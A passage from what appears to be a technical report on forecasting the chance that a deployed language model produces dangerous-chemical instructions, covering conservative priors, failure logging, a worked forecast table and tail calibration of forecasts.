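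Cautious inputs don't always give a cautious answer, because the prior that gives the most pessimistic result depends on the claim being assessed. Zhao and colleagues show that naive attempts to be conservative can be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem with coarse records. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should. If the log records the number of failures but not their type, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. An AI developer should likewise record what each failure was, for instance whether the model gave full instructions or a fragment, and whether a filter caught the output.

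Evidence for the initial belief is hard to find. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at what fraction of similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to meet the target. Developers of language models have no such record for rare failures, so they would struggle to defend a starting confidence of 90% in a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

### What to report

A forecast should include enough detail for someone else to see which parts are calculated and which are judgements. The table gives this detail for the worked example. Its last two rows apply Ord and colleagues' formula to the chance that the worst query has a p above 50%.

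| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Instructions for making a dangerous chemical |
| Quantity forecast | Highest elicitation probability among all deployment queries |
| Evaluation | 1,000 queries sampled from earlier traffic, with fresh responses for the top ten |
| Deployment | 1 billion queries, without web browsing or other tools |
| Largest scale checked | None beyond the 1,000 queries |
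| Central forecast | 28% |
| 95% range if the tail is straight | 5% to 88% |
| 95% range averaged over ξ = −0.1, 0 and 0.1 | 1% to over 99% |
| Chance that the worst query exceeds 50% | 24% if the tail is straight, 40% averaged over shapes |
| Outside the calculation | Kinds of query that make up less than 0.3% of traffic, attackers who adapt, changes in use |
| Judgement about the method | 20% chance of failing badly, and a 70% chance of exceeding 50% if it does |
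| Overall chance of exceeding 50% | 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46% |

The 0.3% in the table is the frequency at which a kind of query has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 1,000 queries. The central forecast is below the original 33% mainly because it no longer uses least squares.

Here, doubt about the method raises the estimated risk only from 40% to 46%, even though the developer gives the method a one-in-five chance of failing badly. In the disaster example, a 1% chance of the method failing multiplied the risk by a thousand. A developer who forecasts a tiny risk should therefore devote most of the report to defending the method. If the forecast risk is large, it is already reason enough to delay the release.

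Publishing the whole distribution, rather than only a range, would also let others check the forecasts once results come in. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* splits the probability of an extreme outcome into the chance of passing a high threshold and the chance, once past it, of going a given distance further. With enough forecasts in this form, reviewers could tell whether a developer misjudges how often models are dangerous enough to pass the threshold or how far past it they go.
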